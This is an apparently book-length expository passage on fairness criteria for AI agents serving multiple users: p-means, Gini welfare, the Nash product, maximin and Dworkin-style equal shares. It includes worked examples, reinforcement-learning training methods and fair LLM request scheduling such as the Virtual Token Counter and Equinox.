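The $p$-mean requires positive returns. At $p=1$ it is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the $n$th root of the product of the returns, which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest return. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that no other family of welfare functions meets a set of requirements that includes monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. In the example, A ranks first when $p$ is above about 0.41, B when $p$ is between about −1.66 and 0.41, and C when $p$ is below about −1.66.

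A p-mean is closer to what Parfit had in mind than a Gini sum is. Under a p-mean, a small benefit to a user at 3 counts $3^{1-p}$ times as much as the same benefit to a user at 9, however well off the other users are. That is 1.7 times at $p=1/2$, 3 times at $p=0$ and 9 times at $p=-1$. A Gini weight depends on rank, so it can change even when the user's own situation does not. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a unit for a user at 5 has a weight of 3 if the others are at 8 and 12, but a weight of 1 if they are at 2 and 4.

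The p-mean has another difficulty, because its ranking depends on where zero is set. Rawls and Parfit care about how well off people are, but an agent usually records only what it has done for them. The user who gets the least from an office assistant may be the best-paid. Suppose each user already has 10 units of well-being from other sources. Adding 10 to every return leaves the Gini ranking unchanged, but at $p=-2$ it moves C from first place to last, because a user with 11 units is no longer in desperate need. If users start from different levels, the Gini ranks can be wrong too. To give priority to the worst-off person and not just to the lowest return, the designer has to measure where each user started.

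### Training an agent for Gini welfare

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train neural networks for this objective. Like the product of returns, the Gini score does not break down into a sum of per-step scores, so the method keeps the users separate until the last moment:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a while and records a separate reward for each user at every step.
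2. From these records a second network, the critic, learns to predict every user's return. Its output is a list, such as (12, 8, 1).
3. The program sorts the list and hands out the weights. If they are 4, 2 and 1, then users 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 1, 2 and 4.
4. For each user, the program estimates a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise that user's return fastest. It multiplies each gradient by the user's weight, adds them up and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction.

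Then the cycle starts again, with new weights if users have changed places. In symbols, if $J_i(\theta)$ is user $i$'s expected return under parameters $\theta$ and $r(i)$ is her rank from the bottom, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta G_w=\sum_i w_{r(i)}\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta).$$

Suppose a small change would take 0.3 units from user 1 and 0.2 from user 2, and give 0.2 to user 3. The sum of returns would fall by 0.3. But the Gini score, with weights of 1, 2 and 4, would rise by $-0.3-0.4+0.8=0.1$, so the policy shifts in that direction. As long as the users' ranking stays the same, the objective is an ordinary weighted sum, and standard algorithms need only modest changes.

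The best policy may have to use chance. Suppose an agent can give one unit to either of two users at each of ten steps, and its situation always looks the same. A policy that considers only the present situation and never randomises will pick the same user every time, for returns of 10 and 0. Tossing a coin at each step gives each user an expected return of 5. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower return and 1/3 on the higher, the first policy scores 3.33 and the second 5. Siddique and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy that considers only the present state, though it may need to randomise. The proof concerns expected returns. The returns users actually receive can be less even, and a memory of past benefits may help to even them out.

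They also note that when this objective gives later rewards less weight, the best plan from the starting state can include an action that would no longer be best if the agent reconsidered from the state it has reached. Ordinary dynamic programming, which builds a plan backwards from its last step, relies on this never happening.

The 2020 tests simulated a conservation programme for sea otters and the abalone they eat, a road junction with four approaches, and a data centre that shares bandwidth among 16 computers. In each, the researchers halved the weight from one rank to the next. The Gini versions of three standard algorithms had higher Gini scores than the originals and less variation among "users", but somewhat worse average results. In an earlier traffic test by Weng, the Gini objective increased the average waiting time by 1.5 per cent, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps, but spread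 waits much more fairly over the lanes. These results established that the training works. Since the users were species, roads and machines, the experiments couldn't show whether people would find the outcome fair, or whether anyone could measure their benefits well enough to sort them.

### Leaving the strength of priority open

Training a policy for one set of weights means choosing them in advance. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training a single network on many randomly chosen sets of weights, which the network receives as an input. Whoever runs the agent can then set the weights after training and get a matching policy. One version also receives each user's total so far, which can change which action it prefers. In the paper's example, two users have already received 10 and 0, and the agent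 can now give them either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the other, an agent that ignores the past prefers the second action, by 5 to 2. An agent that counts the past compares final totals of (10, 10) and (15, 5), and prefers the first action, by 10 to 7.

In three simulated tasks, the new methods had the highest Gini welfare scores among the algorithms compared. In the conservation task, they also produced fairly balanced populations for weights not used in training. Higher welfare did not always mean less inequality. In the task of gathering gold, gems and stones, the version with both memory and randomisation had the best welfare score but more variation than the other new versions, because it collected more overall.

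A cheaper idea is to leave an existing agent alone and adjust its choices as it makes them. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take a policy $\pi$ that somebody has already trained to maximise the sum. They train a separate network to estimate $Q(s,R,a)$, the expected improvement in Gini welfare from action $a$ in state $s$ when users' totals so far are $R$. The adjusted agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

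$$\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,R,a)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger correction. The agent has to be able to see each user's reward separately while it is running.

The method did well in the conservation task, where the adjusted agents achieved the highest minimum populations of all the versions. In a simulated farm with four crops, it hardly helped the worst-off crop. The table gives results for PPO, a common training algorithm.

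| Version of PPO | Total reward | Lowest crop | Highest crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same, adjusted in use | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained for Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The paper presents the middle row as a gain in fairness without a loss of efficiency. Variation among the crops did fall, but someone who cares about the worst-off would see almost no change. The formula multiplies the original policy's probabilities, so an action that the policy almost never takes tends to stay rare, which may be why the lowest crop remained neglected. Full training doesn't reliably help the lowest crop either. With the two other algorithms in the study, training for Gini welfare left that crop at 0.00 and 0.05. Where the training worked, it gave the lowest crop 52 units and reduced the total by 217.

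Kim and colleagues let the people in charge compare policies instead of weights. Their method produces a small set of policies. For every $p$ from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible p-mean. In the example with three policies, B alone is enough for $\alpha=0.75$. It falls furthest short of the best policy under maximin, where it scores 3 and C scores 4.

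The algorithm starts at a very low value of $p$,

$$p_0=-\frac{\ln n}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where the p-mean is at most $1/\alpha$ times the lowest return. The best policy for $p_0$ is therefore good enough for every lower $p$ as well, including maximin. For three users and $\alpha=0.9$, $p_0$ is about −10.4. The algorithm then looks for a higher $p$ up to which the same policy is still good enough, finds the best policy there, and repeats until it reaches 1. It can test a whole interval at once because a p-mean never falls as $p$ rises. If a policy's score at the bottom of an interval is at least $\alpha$ times the best possible score at the top, it is good enough everywhere in between. The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, and this limit doesn't depend on the number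 of users.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on data from ARMMAN's calls to mothers, with objectives that favoured different social groups. One policy achieved at least 92.4 per cent of the best score at every $p$, two achieved 98.2 per cent, and seven covered the range almost perfectly. Finding those seven took 69 optimisations. A quicker method, which keeps splitting the worst-covered interval, needed only seven optimisations and achieved 99.0 per cent. Ten policies or fewer were also enough in simulations of disaster relief and taxi dispatch. The policies all came from a limited set trained beforehand, so the best score is only the best within that set.

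A set like this makes the moral choice easier to see because staff can look at what each policy does for older women or for women with little schooling, which is more informative than a value of $p$. But a set with a nearly perfect score can still leave out a policy that would treat some users very differently. At $p=0.41$, policies A and B have practically the same p-mean, even though user 3 gets 1 under A and 3 under B. An algorithm that has found one of them therefore doesn't need to include the other.

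### The user who is costly to help

If the agent follows maximin and always puts the worst-off user first, someone it can barely help may use up all its resources. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Maximin would require giving the drug to the cancer patient. Arrow adds that medicine could keep some people barely alive at a cost that would reduce everyone else to poverty, and that maximin would apparently require this.

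Rawls answered that such cases won't arise in practice, because in a well-ordered society the fortunes of the best-off and the worst-off rise together. Arrow thought this plainly false, and noted that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum would lead to the same policies. Rawls's answer doesn't work for an agent with a fixed budget, since an hour spent on one user can't be spent on another.

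The earlier example shows how much is at stake. An agent has twelve tries to divide among three questions, whose success rates per try are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01. If a user's benefit is the chance of getting an answer, the best divisions are as follows.

| Rule | Tries (easy, middle, hard) | Chance of an answer, per cent | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 2, 10, 0 | 99, 97, 0 | 1.96 |
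| Gini weights 4, 2, 1 | 2, 8, 2 | 99, 94, 2 | 1.95 |
| Gini weights 16, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 5 | 90, 88, 5 | 1.83 |
| Maximin | 1, 1, 10 | 90, 30, 10 | 1.30 |

Maximin spends ten of the twelve tries on a question that will probably remain unsolved, which leaves the user with the middle question worse off. Gini weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the user with the hard question some effort and barely lower the total. The objection counts heavily against maximin and leximin but only slightly against Parfit's view, on which a large enough benefit to others can outweigh a small one to the worst-off, so the healthy patient in Harsanyi's example can get the antibiotic.

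Finite weights can bring the problem back when there are many users. If each weight is half the one before, as in the 2020 experiments, the first weight is larger than the sum of all the others. With a thousand users, the agent would take one unit from each of the other 999 to give one unit to the worst-off user, provided the users' ranking stayed the same. If the weights instead fell evenly from 1,000 to 1, the same losses would count almost 500 times as much as the gain. With three users, both patterns look like moderate priority (4, 2, 1 and 3, 2, 1), so testing the weights only on a small team doesn't show a designer how much priority they give in a large group.

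## The case for the Nash product as a compromise

Gini weights and p-means leave the designer to decide how strongly to favour the worst-off. The Nash product, which corresponds to $p=0$, fixes that choice. The better argument for it is that it picks the same policy whatever units we use for each user's benefit, which matters a great deal if nobody knows how to compare one user's benefit with another's. People also often recommend it as a middle course between maximising the sum and maximin, but this is a weaker argument because many other rules also fall between the two.

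### Nash's bargaining problem

The Nash product comes from a theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to gain when several deals would benefit both of them. He described each person's preferences with a utility function that is zero at what that person gets without a deal. The unit is still arbitrary, because doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change which outcomes or gambles she prefers.

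Nash required three things of a solution. No other available deal may be better for both people. If their positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. And removing deals they would have passed over must not change the deal they settle on. The only rule that meets these conditions is to maximise the product of the two people's gains.

Because the choice of units is free, the proof starts by rescaling each person's utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives both people a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above the maximum of 1. The next step is to make the set of deals symmetric by adding imaginary ones whose gains total at most 2. In this larger set, the first two conditions require choosing (1, 1). By the third condition, (1, 1) remains the choice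 after the imaginary deals are removed.

In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Giving it to Jack lowers Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60. Maximizing the sum would instead leave the ball with Bill, because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack.

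The users of an AI agent don't usually bargain with one another. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, turned the Nash product into a welfare function for a whole society. They measured each person's gains from an "origin", one of the worst states for everybody, instead of from the absence of a deal.

### Percentage gains and losses

A small change raises the product if the users' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses:

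$$\Delta\ln\prod_i u_i\approx\sum_i\frac{\Delta u_i}{u_i}.$$

For large changes we have to multiply instead of adding percentages. Going from policy A to policy C multiplies the three users' returns by 5/12, 5/8 and 4, and their product by 1.04, so C is slightly better. Adding percentages wouldn't show which policy is better, because the percentage gains exceed the losses whether we switch from A to C or from C to A.

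Network engineers call the same idea proportional fairness. A division is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible division would change users' returns by percentages that add up to zero or less. Policy B passes this test. Switching to A would change the returns by +33, +33 and −67 per cent, which add up to zero after allowing for rounding. Switching to C would change them by −44, −17 and +33 per cent, which add up to less than zero. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan applied the idea to data traffic in *Rate control in communication networks* (1998). They showed that when each connection follows simple rules for adjusting its speed in response to congestion signals, the speeds settle at a proportionally fair division.

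Suppose one long connection crosses two links, each of which also carries a local connection, and each link has a capacity of 1. Maximizing the total gives the long connection nothing and each local connection 1. Maximin gives every connection a half. The proportionally fair division gives the long connection a third and each local connection two-thirds. The long connection gets less because it uses twice as much capacity for the same rate, but it still gets some.

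The test also protects every user. If $q^*$ is the policy with the largest product and $q$ is any other, the condition on percentage changes is equivalent to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{V_i(q)}{V_i(q^*)}\le n,$$

where $V_i$ is user $i$'s expected return. None of these ratios can exceed $n$, so each user gets at least $1/n$ of the most that any policy could give her, provided the agent can choose between policies at random. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, state this guarantee in comparison with maximin and show that it can't be improved.

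Their proof suggests an example with ten users. One action gives nine of them 1 each and the tenth almost nothing, and the other gives everyone 0.01. Under maximin, the agent always takes the second action. Under the Nash product, it takes the first about nine times in ten, so nine users average about 0.9 each and the tenth about 0.001. The tenth user gets nine-tenths less than she would under maximin, but few people would choose maximin here.

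### Benefits without a common unit

Suppose we measure user 3's benefit in units a third the size. Her numbers triple, although nothing has happened to her.

| Policy | Returns, with user 3's tripled | Sum | Product | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 8, 3 | 23 | 288 | 3 |
| B | 9, 6, 9 | **24** | **486** | **6** |
| C | 5, 5, 12 | 22 | 300 | 5 |

Before the change of units, A was best under the sum and C was best under maximin. The change alone makes B best under both. B was already best under the product and remains so, because the change triples every policy's product.

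If the benefits share a natural unit, such as weeks of listening at ARMMAN, nobody has a reason to triple one person's numbers. But an office assistant might record minutes saved for a programmer and ratings out of five for a designer, and no fact about either person determines how many minutes equal one rating point. With the sum or maximin, whoever picks the scales partly decides who gets the agent's help.

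Users may also choose the scales of their own reports. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) concerns systems in which people earn credits by giving way to others and spend them to go first. It points out that if a system gives priority to whoever reports the most urgent need, everyone has an incentive to exaggerate. Under the Nash product, a user who triples all her reports gains nothing, but she can still gain by distorting the differences between them. If user 3 reported returns of 1, 1 and 4 instead of 1, 3 and 4, the products would be 96, 54 and 100, and the agent would switch from B to C, which is better for her.

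The karma paper also objects to describing the product as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because trading one user's loss against another's gain already assumes that we can compare the two. That seems right, but the product also involves a comparison. It counts a 1 per cent gain for one user as making up for a 1 per cent loss to another, and somebody who knew more about the two users might disagree.

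### Four axioms

Mandal and Gan adapt Nakamura and Kaneko's axioms to an agent that makes a series of decisions. Two of the adapted axioms are monotonicity and symmetry, which Mandal and Gan call Pareto optimality and anonymity. Continuity requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two scores the same as the first. The last axiom, "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", requires that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio of each user's return under one policy to their return under the other.

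The product is provably the only welfare function that satisfies all four axioms, apart from functions that always rank policies the same way the product does. The case of two users shows the main idea. By symmetry, returns of (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good. Moving from (1, 2) to (2, 1) doubles one user's return and halves the other's, so by the ratio axiom any such change is neutral, and (20, 5) is as good as (10, 10). The same argument works for factors other than 2. Lists of returns with equal products are therefore equally good, and monotonicity ranks larger products above smaller ones.

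Maximin violates monotonicity and the ratio axiom, while generalized Gini welfare violates only the ratio axiom, whatever its weights. Mandal and Gan say only that the sum violates basic axioms, but the example with tripled numbers shows that it violates the ratio axiom too.

The case for the product therefore depends almost entirely on that one axiom, which is far from obvious if benefits can be compared. Suppose an assistant saves user 1 one minute and user 2 one hour, and can double either saving. The ratio axiom, together with symmetry, makes the two improvements equally good, although one saves an extra minute and the other an extra hour. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's view that we can compare people's gains, if only roughly, has good reason to reject the axiom. If we can't compare them, it is hard to see what a ranking could depend on other than ratios.

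### Learning to maximise the product

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over users, but the agent still can't score each step separately and add up the results, because the logarithm of a user's total is not the sum of the logarithms of its parts. Giving user $i$ one more unit raises the score by about $1/u_i$, and $u_i$ depends on everything that user has received and will receive.

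Fan and colleagues therefore changed Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward still to come. In their version, every entry is a list with one estimate per user. The agent repeats four steps:

1. For each possible action, it adds the returns that the table predicts to what each user has received so far. It takes the action with the largest product of totals, apart from occasional random choices to explore.
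2. It observes the users' rewards, $r$, and the next state, $s'$.
3. It finds the action $a^*$ in the next state whose predicted returns have the largest product. It then moves the old entry part of the way towards the rewards it has just seen plus those predicted returns:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)-Q(s,a)\big].$$

4. It adds the rewards, discounted for the time that has passed, to the users' running totals.

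Suppose two users have received benefits of 10 and 2 so far, and the agent must choose between an action that adds 6 and 1 and another that adds 1 and 5. If the agent multiplies only the new benefits, it prefers the first action, because 6 × 1 = 6 is more than 1 × 5 = 5. If it multiplies each user's total benefits, it prefers the second, because 11 × 7 = 77 is more than 16 × 3 = 48.

The method achieved the highest average product in both of the paper's simulations. In one, a taxi that could carry one passenger at a time served several routes, which represented users. Maximising a weighted sum of the routes' rewards never led the taxi to serve them all, whatever the weights. In the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent that maximised a weighted sum turned to swords and ignored gems, while the agent that maximised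 the product kept roughly the same balance. Learning took longer as the number of users grew.

Fan and colleagues also offer a proof that the table always converges, but it relies on the claim that updating any two tables brings them closer together, which isn't always true. Suppose one table's predicted returns for two actions are (1, 10) and (10, 0.99), and another's are (1, 10) and (10, 1.01). The tables are almost identical, but the best action differs between them, so the update can move them far apart.

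Finding the best policy can be hard even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Fan and colleagues consider an agent that hands out indivisible items, one per step, each to a single user. Its best policy is the division of items with the largest product of users' returns. Earlier work had shown that finding this division is APX-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation beyond a certain accuracy unless P = NP. The difficulty disappears if the agent instead maximizes the product of *expected* returns, because a 50% chance of an item then counts as half the item. Mandal and Gan compute the best policy for that aim efficiently.

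A simple rule may be good enough over a long run of small decisions. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) studies a rule that gives each item, as it arrives, to the user for whom it raises the welfare score most. If the items keep coming from the same distribution, the average shortfall from the best division in hindsight shrinks almost in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ items. If the distribution keeps changing unpredictably, every method without past data has a lasting shortfall, but records of a single earlier run are enough to remove it. The model assumes that giving someone an item doesn't affect what arrives next, whereas an assistant's choices often affect later requests.

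### Ten users and one playlist

Often the agent has no numbers for benefit and learns only which of two options a user prefers. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) gives the example of background music in a shared workplace. In each round the agent tries two options, and every user reports which she prefers. The paper assumes each user has a favourite, which she would choose over any other option more than half the time. An option's benefit to her is twice the probability that she prefers it to her favourite. The favourite itself scores 1, and an option that always loses to it scores 0.

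Their main algorithm first runs a tournament to find each user's favourite option. It then compares every other option with those favourites many times, works out which random mixture of options gives the largest product of the users' benefits, and plays that mixture from then on. The researchers compared it with versions that maximise the sum and with a lottery that picks a user at random and plays her favourite. The table gives average results from 30 simulated runs with ten users and ten options. For the sum, it shows whichever version did best on each measure.

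| Rule | Average benefit | Worst-off user's benefit | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 113,473 | 47,101 | 0.200 |
| Largest product | 110,179 | 70,546 | 0.118 |
| Lottery over users | 100,076 | 73,568 | 0.088 |

The Nash product lowered the average benefit by 3 per cent and raised the worst-off user's benefit by 50 per cent. The lottery gave the worst-off user slightly more, though the difference is within the statistical error, and its average benefit was 9 per cent lower than the product's.

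The researchers then gave the same favourite to five of the ten users, and later to seven. As the majority grew, the sum-maximising versions played its favourite more often, the worst-off user's benefit fell and inequality rose. The product versions kept inequality low and the worst-off user's benefit high, and this time they also beat the lottery. This is probably because a lottery over users plays each favourite in proportion to the number of users who share it, and never plays a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

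Where no compromise exists, the product does no better than the lottery. If seven users benefit only from one option and three only from another, the agent maximises $x^7(1-x)^3$, where $x$ is the majority's share of the time, by setting $x = 0.7$. The sum would give the majority all of the time available, and maximin would give it half. The product gives a minority time in proportion to its numbers. Many people would accept this as fair, but it leaves the minority's members worse off than maximin would.

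In a test with real preferences, Ahmed and Ghasemi sorted 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi into clusters and treated each cluster as a user. With five clusters, the product versions had the least inequality and the best result for the worst-off user. With ten clusters, the lottery did slightly better on both measures.

An agent can lose more while learning many users' preferences than while learning one user's. To find out how other options compare with one user's favourite, it has to keep choosing that favourite, even if the other users get nothing from it. Over $T$ rounds, its worst-case loss grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ whatever method it uses, whereas with a single set of preferences the loss can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

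Other experiments suggest that the product often favours the same methods as maximin. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) compares ways of training an AI system on the differing preferences of 12 or 100 users. Its own method had the highest product in all 16 settings and the highest benefit for the worst-off user in 15.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies games in which several learning agents, rather than the users of one agent, have to share a harvest. In one game, the training method chosen by total harvest produced 1,405 apples, while the one chosen by the Nash product produced 1,353 but divided them much more evenly. In another, choosing by the Nash product favoured settings that made the agents equal by reducing what they produced, which the paper calls "the failure mode of the metric".

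### Where zero is

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that a barely noticeable change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for other people. If user 3's return doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the Nash product rises even if user 1's return falls from 12 to just over 6.

The agent with twelve tries at three questions has a milder form of this problem. To maximise the product of the users' chances of an answer, it gives one try to the easy question, four to the middle one and seven to the hard one, for chances of 90, 76 and 7 per cent. More than half the effort goes to a question that will almost certainly remain unsolved. The product is higher than with a split of 1, 6 and 5 because it depends on proportional changes. Moving two tries from the middle question to the hard one raises the hard question's chance by only 2 percentage points, but that is a 39 per cent increase,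 while the middle question's chance falls by 14 per cent of its value.

If no policy can help one of the users, every policy has a product of 0, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Programmers usually get round this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to each return and maximising

$$\sum_i\ln(u_i+\lambda).$$

Fan and colleagues add such a constant, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* adds 5. The constant, $\lambda$, determines how much others must give up for a user who has nothing. To raise her from 0 to 1, the agent would be willing to cut another user from 12 to 9.2 if $\lambda$ is 5, to 5.5 if it is 1, and to 0.01 if it is 0.001.

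Adding the constant also takes away the product's main advantage, because the choice now depends on the units used for each user's returns. With 5 added to every return, A beats B by 1,326 to 1,232. If we triple user 3's returns before adding 5, B beats A by 2,156 to 1,768.

A designer who avoids the constant still has to decide what zero means. Suppose two users divide ten units of benefit, and user 1 could get four units from another assistant if they failed to agree. If zero means what each user would get without a deal, as in Nash's theory, the agent maximises $(x-4)(10-x)$, which gives user 1 seven units and user 2 three. If instead user 1 already has four units from elsewhere and zero means having nothing, the agent maximises $(x+4)(10-x)$, which gives user 1 three units and user 2 seven. Without the four outside units, each user would get five, so user 1's advantage increases the help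 she gets in the first case and reduces it in the second.

Nash's zero makes sense for bargainers, who can walk away, but it is much harder to defend for a team assistant because it gives the most to the people who need the assistant least. A zero at the worst possible state fits the idea of fairness better, but the designer then has to know how far above that state each user is. That requires much of the information about well-being that the product was supposed to make unnecessary. On the playlist study's scale, for example, a user who always picks jazz over folk gets a score of 0 for folk, even if she enjoys it very much.

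Under the Nash product, users who gain easily also keep their advantage. In the earlier example of an agent with ten hours to divide, $x$ hours give one user a benefit of $3\sqrt{x}$ and the other $\sqrt{x}$. Maximizing the sum gives the first user nine hours, and maximin gives her one. The product gives each user five hours, because the factor of 3 multiplies the product by the same amount however the agent divides its time. If the 3 reflects only how someone recorded the benefits, the agent is right to ignore it. If the first user really does benefit three times as much from the same help, a utilitarian would give her more time, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off would give her less.

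## The case for fair shares of service, equal or by claim

In the last example, the Nash product gives both users five hours, even if one of them really benefits three times as much as the other. Some people would split the time evenly for a simpler reason. They think an agent owes each user a fair share of its service and isn't responsible for what the user does with it. If someone spends her hours with the office assistant on a novel that nobody will read, she has no claim to extra hours, nor does a colleague who would have used the time better have a claim to hers.

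### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this view in 1981 in two articles, both titled *What Is Equality?* In the first, he argues against the idea that people should end up equally well off. He imagines a man called Louis, who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste and then finds that an ordinary income no longer satisfies him. If everyone must be equally well off, the others have to pay for Louis's new taste, which Dworkin thought unfair.

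In the second article, Dworkin proposes that people should have equal resources. In his example, shipwrecked strangers on a desert island each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on the island. The auction ends when nobody wants to change a bid. The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, because anyone who preferred someone else's purchases could have bid for them himself.

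We could auction an agent's time in the same way. Suppose an assistant has six daytime hours and six overnight hours to offer. A support worker with customers waiting gets 3 units of benefit from a daytime hour and 1 from an overnight hour. An analyst who runs long jobs gets 1 and 2. Each has 60 credits to spend. At 10 credits an hour, the support worker buys all the daytime hours and the analyst buys all the overnight hours, for benefits of 18 and 12. Splitting both kinds of hour evenly would have given them 12 and 9. Neither envies the other, and nobody had to compare one person's benefits with the other's. The mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that when benefits add up hour by hour, as here, equal budgets lead to the division with the largest product of benefits, so someone who favours the Nash product would divide these hours in the same way.

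Dworkin held people responsible for their tastes and ambitions, but not for their disabilities. To decide how much compensation a disabled person should get, he asked what insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability and had the same amount of money to spend. An AI office assistant might apply this idea by reserving some time for users who need longer because they are dyslexic.

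Without such a reserve, equal shares face an objection that Amartya Sen raised against Rawls in *Equality of What?* (1980). Someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get around equally well, so she can do less with the same income. Likewise, the same allowance of tokens provides less help to people who write in a language whose words the model splits into more tokens.

There is also a practical argument for dividing service, which probably persuades more engineers than Dworkin's does. An agent's logs record how many tokens it processed for each user and how long each user waited, but seldom show whether a finished report was useful. Dividing service doesn't require a common unit of benefit or a zero point on the benefit scale, and users gain nothing by exaggerating how much the agent helps them.

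Equal shares also waste less if users can pass on what they don't need. In the earlier example of twelve tries at three questions, an even split leads to 1.80 solved questions on average. If the user with the easy question stops after two tries and the other two users get five each, the chances of an answer become 99, 83 and 5 per cent, and the average rises to 1.87. That closes nearly half the gap to the maximum of 1.96, and everyone still gets some tries.

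### Counting tokens

Computers that run a language model for many customers often handle requests in the order they arrive. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that a customer who sends a flood of requests can then slow down everyone else's. Many providers prevent this by limiting how many requests each customer can send per minute. But the limit applies even when machines are idle, and it ignores how long the requests are. If one customer's requests are 2,000 tokens long and another's are 200, serving the same number of requests from each means processing ten times as many tokens for the first customer.

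Sheng and colleagues adapted a method called fair queueing, which engineers developed for computer networks. With $n$ customers, each is entitled to at least $1/n$ of the capacity, and the others may use whatever part of it that customer leaves idle. To measure a customer's service, they add up tokens at different prices:

$$W=w_p\,n_p+w_q\,n_q.$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of input tokens the model has read for the customer, $n_q$ is the number of output tokens it has written, and $w_p$ and $w_q$ are their prices. Output usually costs more because the model can read many input tokens at once but writes its answer one token at a time.

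Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total of $W$ for each customer. The machine works on a batch of requests together, and the scheduler decides which requests join the batch:

1. When there is room in the batch, the scheduler finds the waiting customer with the lowest counter and starts that customer's next request. It adds the cost of the input to the counter.
2. Each time the model writes more tokens, the scheduler adds their cost to the counters of the customers who asked for them. It therefore doesn't need to know in advance how long an answer will be.
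3. When a customer who had nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler compares that customer's counter with the lowest counter among those already waiting. If the newcomer's is lower, the scheduler raises it to the same level.

Suppose each input token counts as one unit of service, each output token counts as two, and the machine handles one request at a time. User 1 sends long requests of 1,000 input and 500 output tokens, which use 2,000 units each. User 2 sends short requests of 100 input and 50 output tokens, which use 200 units each.

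| What happens | User 1's counter | User 2's counter |
|---|---|---|
| Both users begin | 0 | 0 |
| The machine handles one request from user 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| It handles ten requests from user 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| User 2 goes to lunch, and it handles three more from user 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| User 2 comes back, and the scheduler raises her counter | 8,000 | 8,000 |

While both users have work waiting, the scheduler handles ten of user 2's short requests for every long one from user 1. While user 2 is at lunch, user 1 has the whole machine. If the scheduler did not raise user 2's counter when she returned, it would handle thirty of her requests in a row before going back to user 1. Raising the counter prevents users from saving up unused service, which is one answer to how far back an agent should look when it divides service fairly.

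Sheng and colleagues also prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. The counters of two waiting customers never differ by more than a fixed amount, $U$, which depends on the longest permitted input and the size of the batch. The service they get therefore differs by at most $2U$ over any period, however long, in which both have requests waiting. This limit is within a factor of two of the best possible for a scheduler of this kind.

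### Equal tokens, unequal waits

Two users can receive equal numbers of tokens and very different service. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, compared many short requests with a few long ones that used the same total number of tokens. The users' waiting times differed, and so did the load on the machines. The researchers therefore replaced the single token counter with two. The first measures service to the user. For users with equal priority, each new request adds

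$$\frac{\text{input tokens}+4\times\text{output tokens}}{1+0.1\times(\text{waiting time}+\text{predicted running time})}$$

to this counter. A request with 100 input and 100 output tokens has a numerator of 500. If it starts at once and should take 10 seconds, it adds 250 to the counter. If it has already waited 20 seconds, it adds only 125, so its user gets another turn sooner.

The other counter measures use of the machine, by multiplying the speed at which it processes tokens by the share of its capacity in use. The scheduler combines the two counters, giving more weight to service, and chooses the user with the lowest score. Correcting for delay makes sense on fairness grounds, since a late answer is worth less to most people. The machine counter is there mainly for the operator's benefit, and it is harder to justify as fair, since a user's score can rise faster just because her request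 ran at a busy moment.

Equinox has to predict how long each answer will be, so the researchers trained several specialised models to do this. They report up to 1.3 times the output of the Virtual Token Counter, a 60 per cent shorter wait for the first token, and a 13 per cent gain on their measure of fairness.

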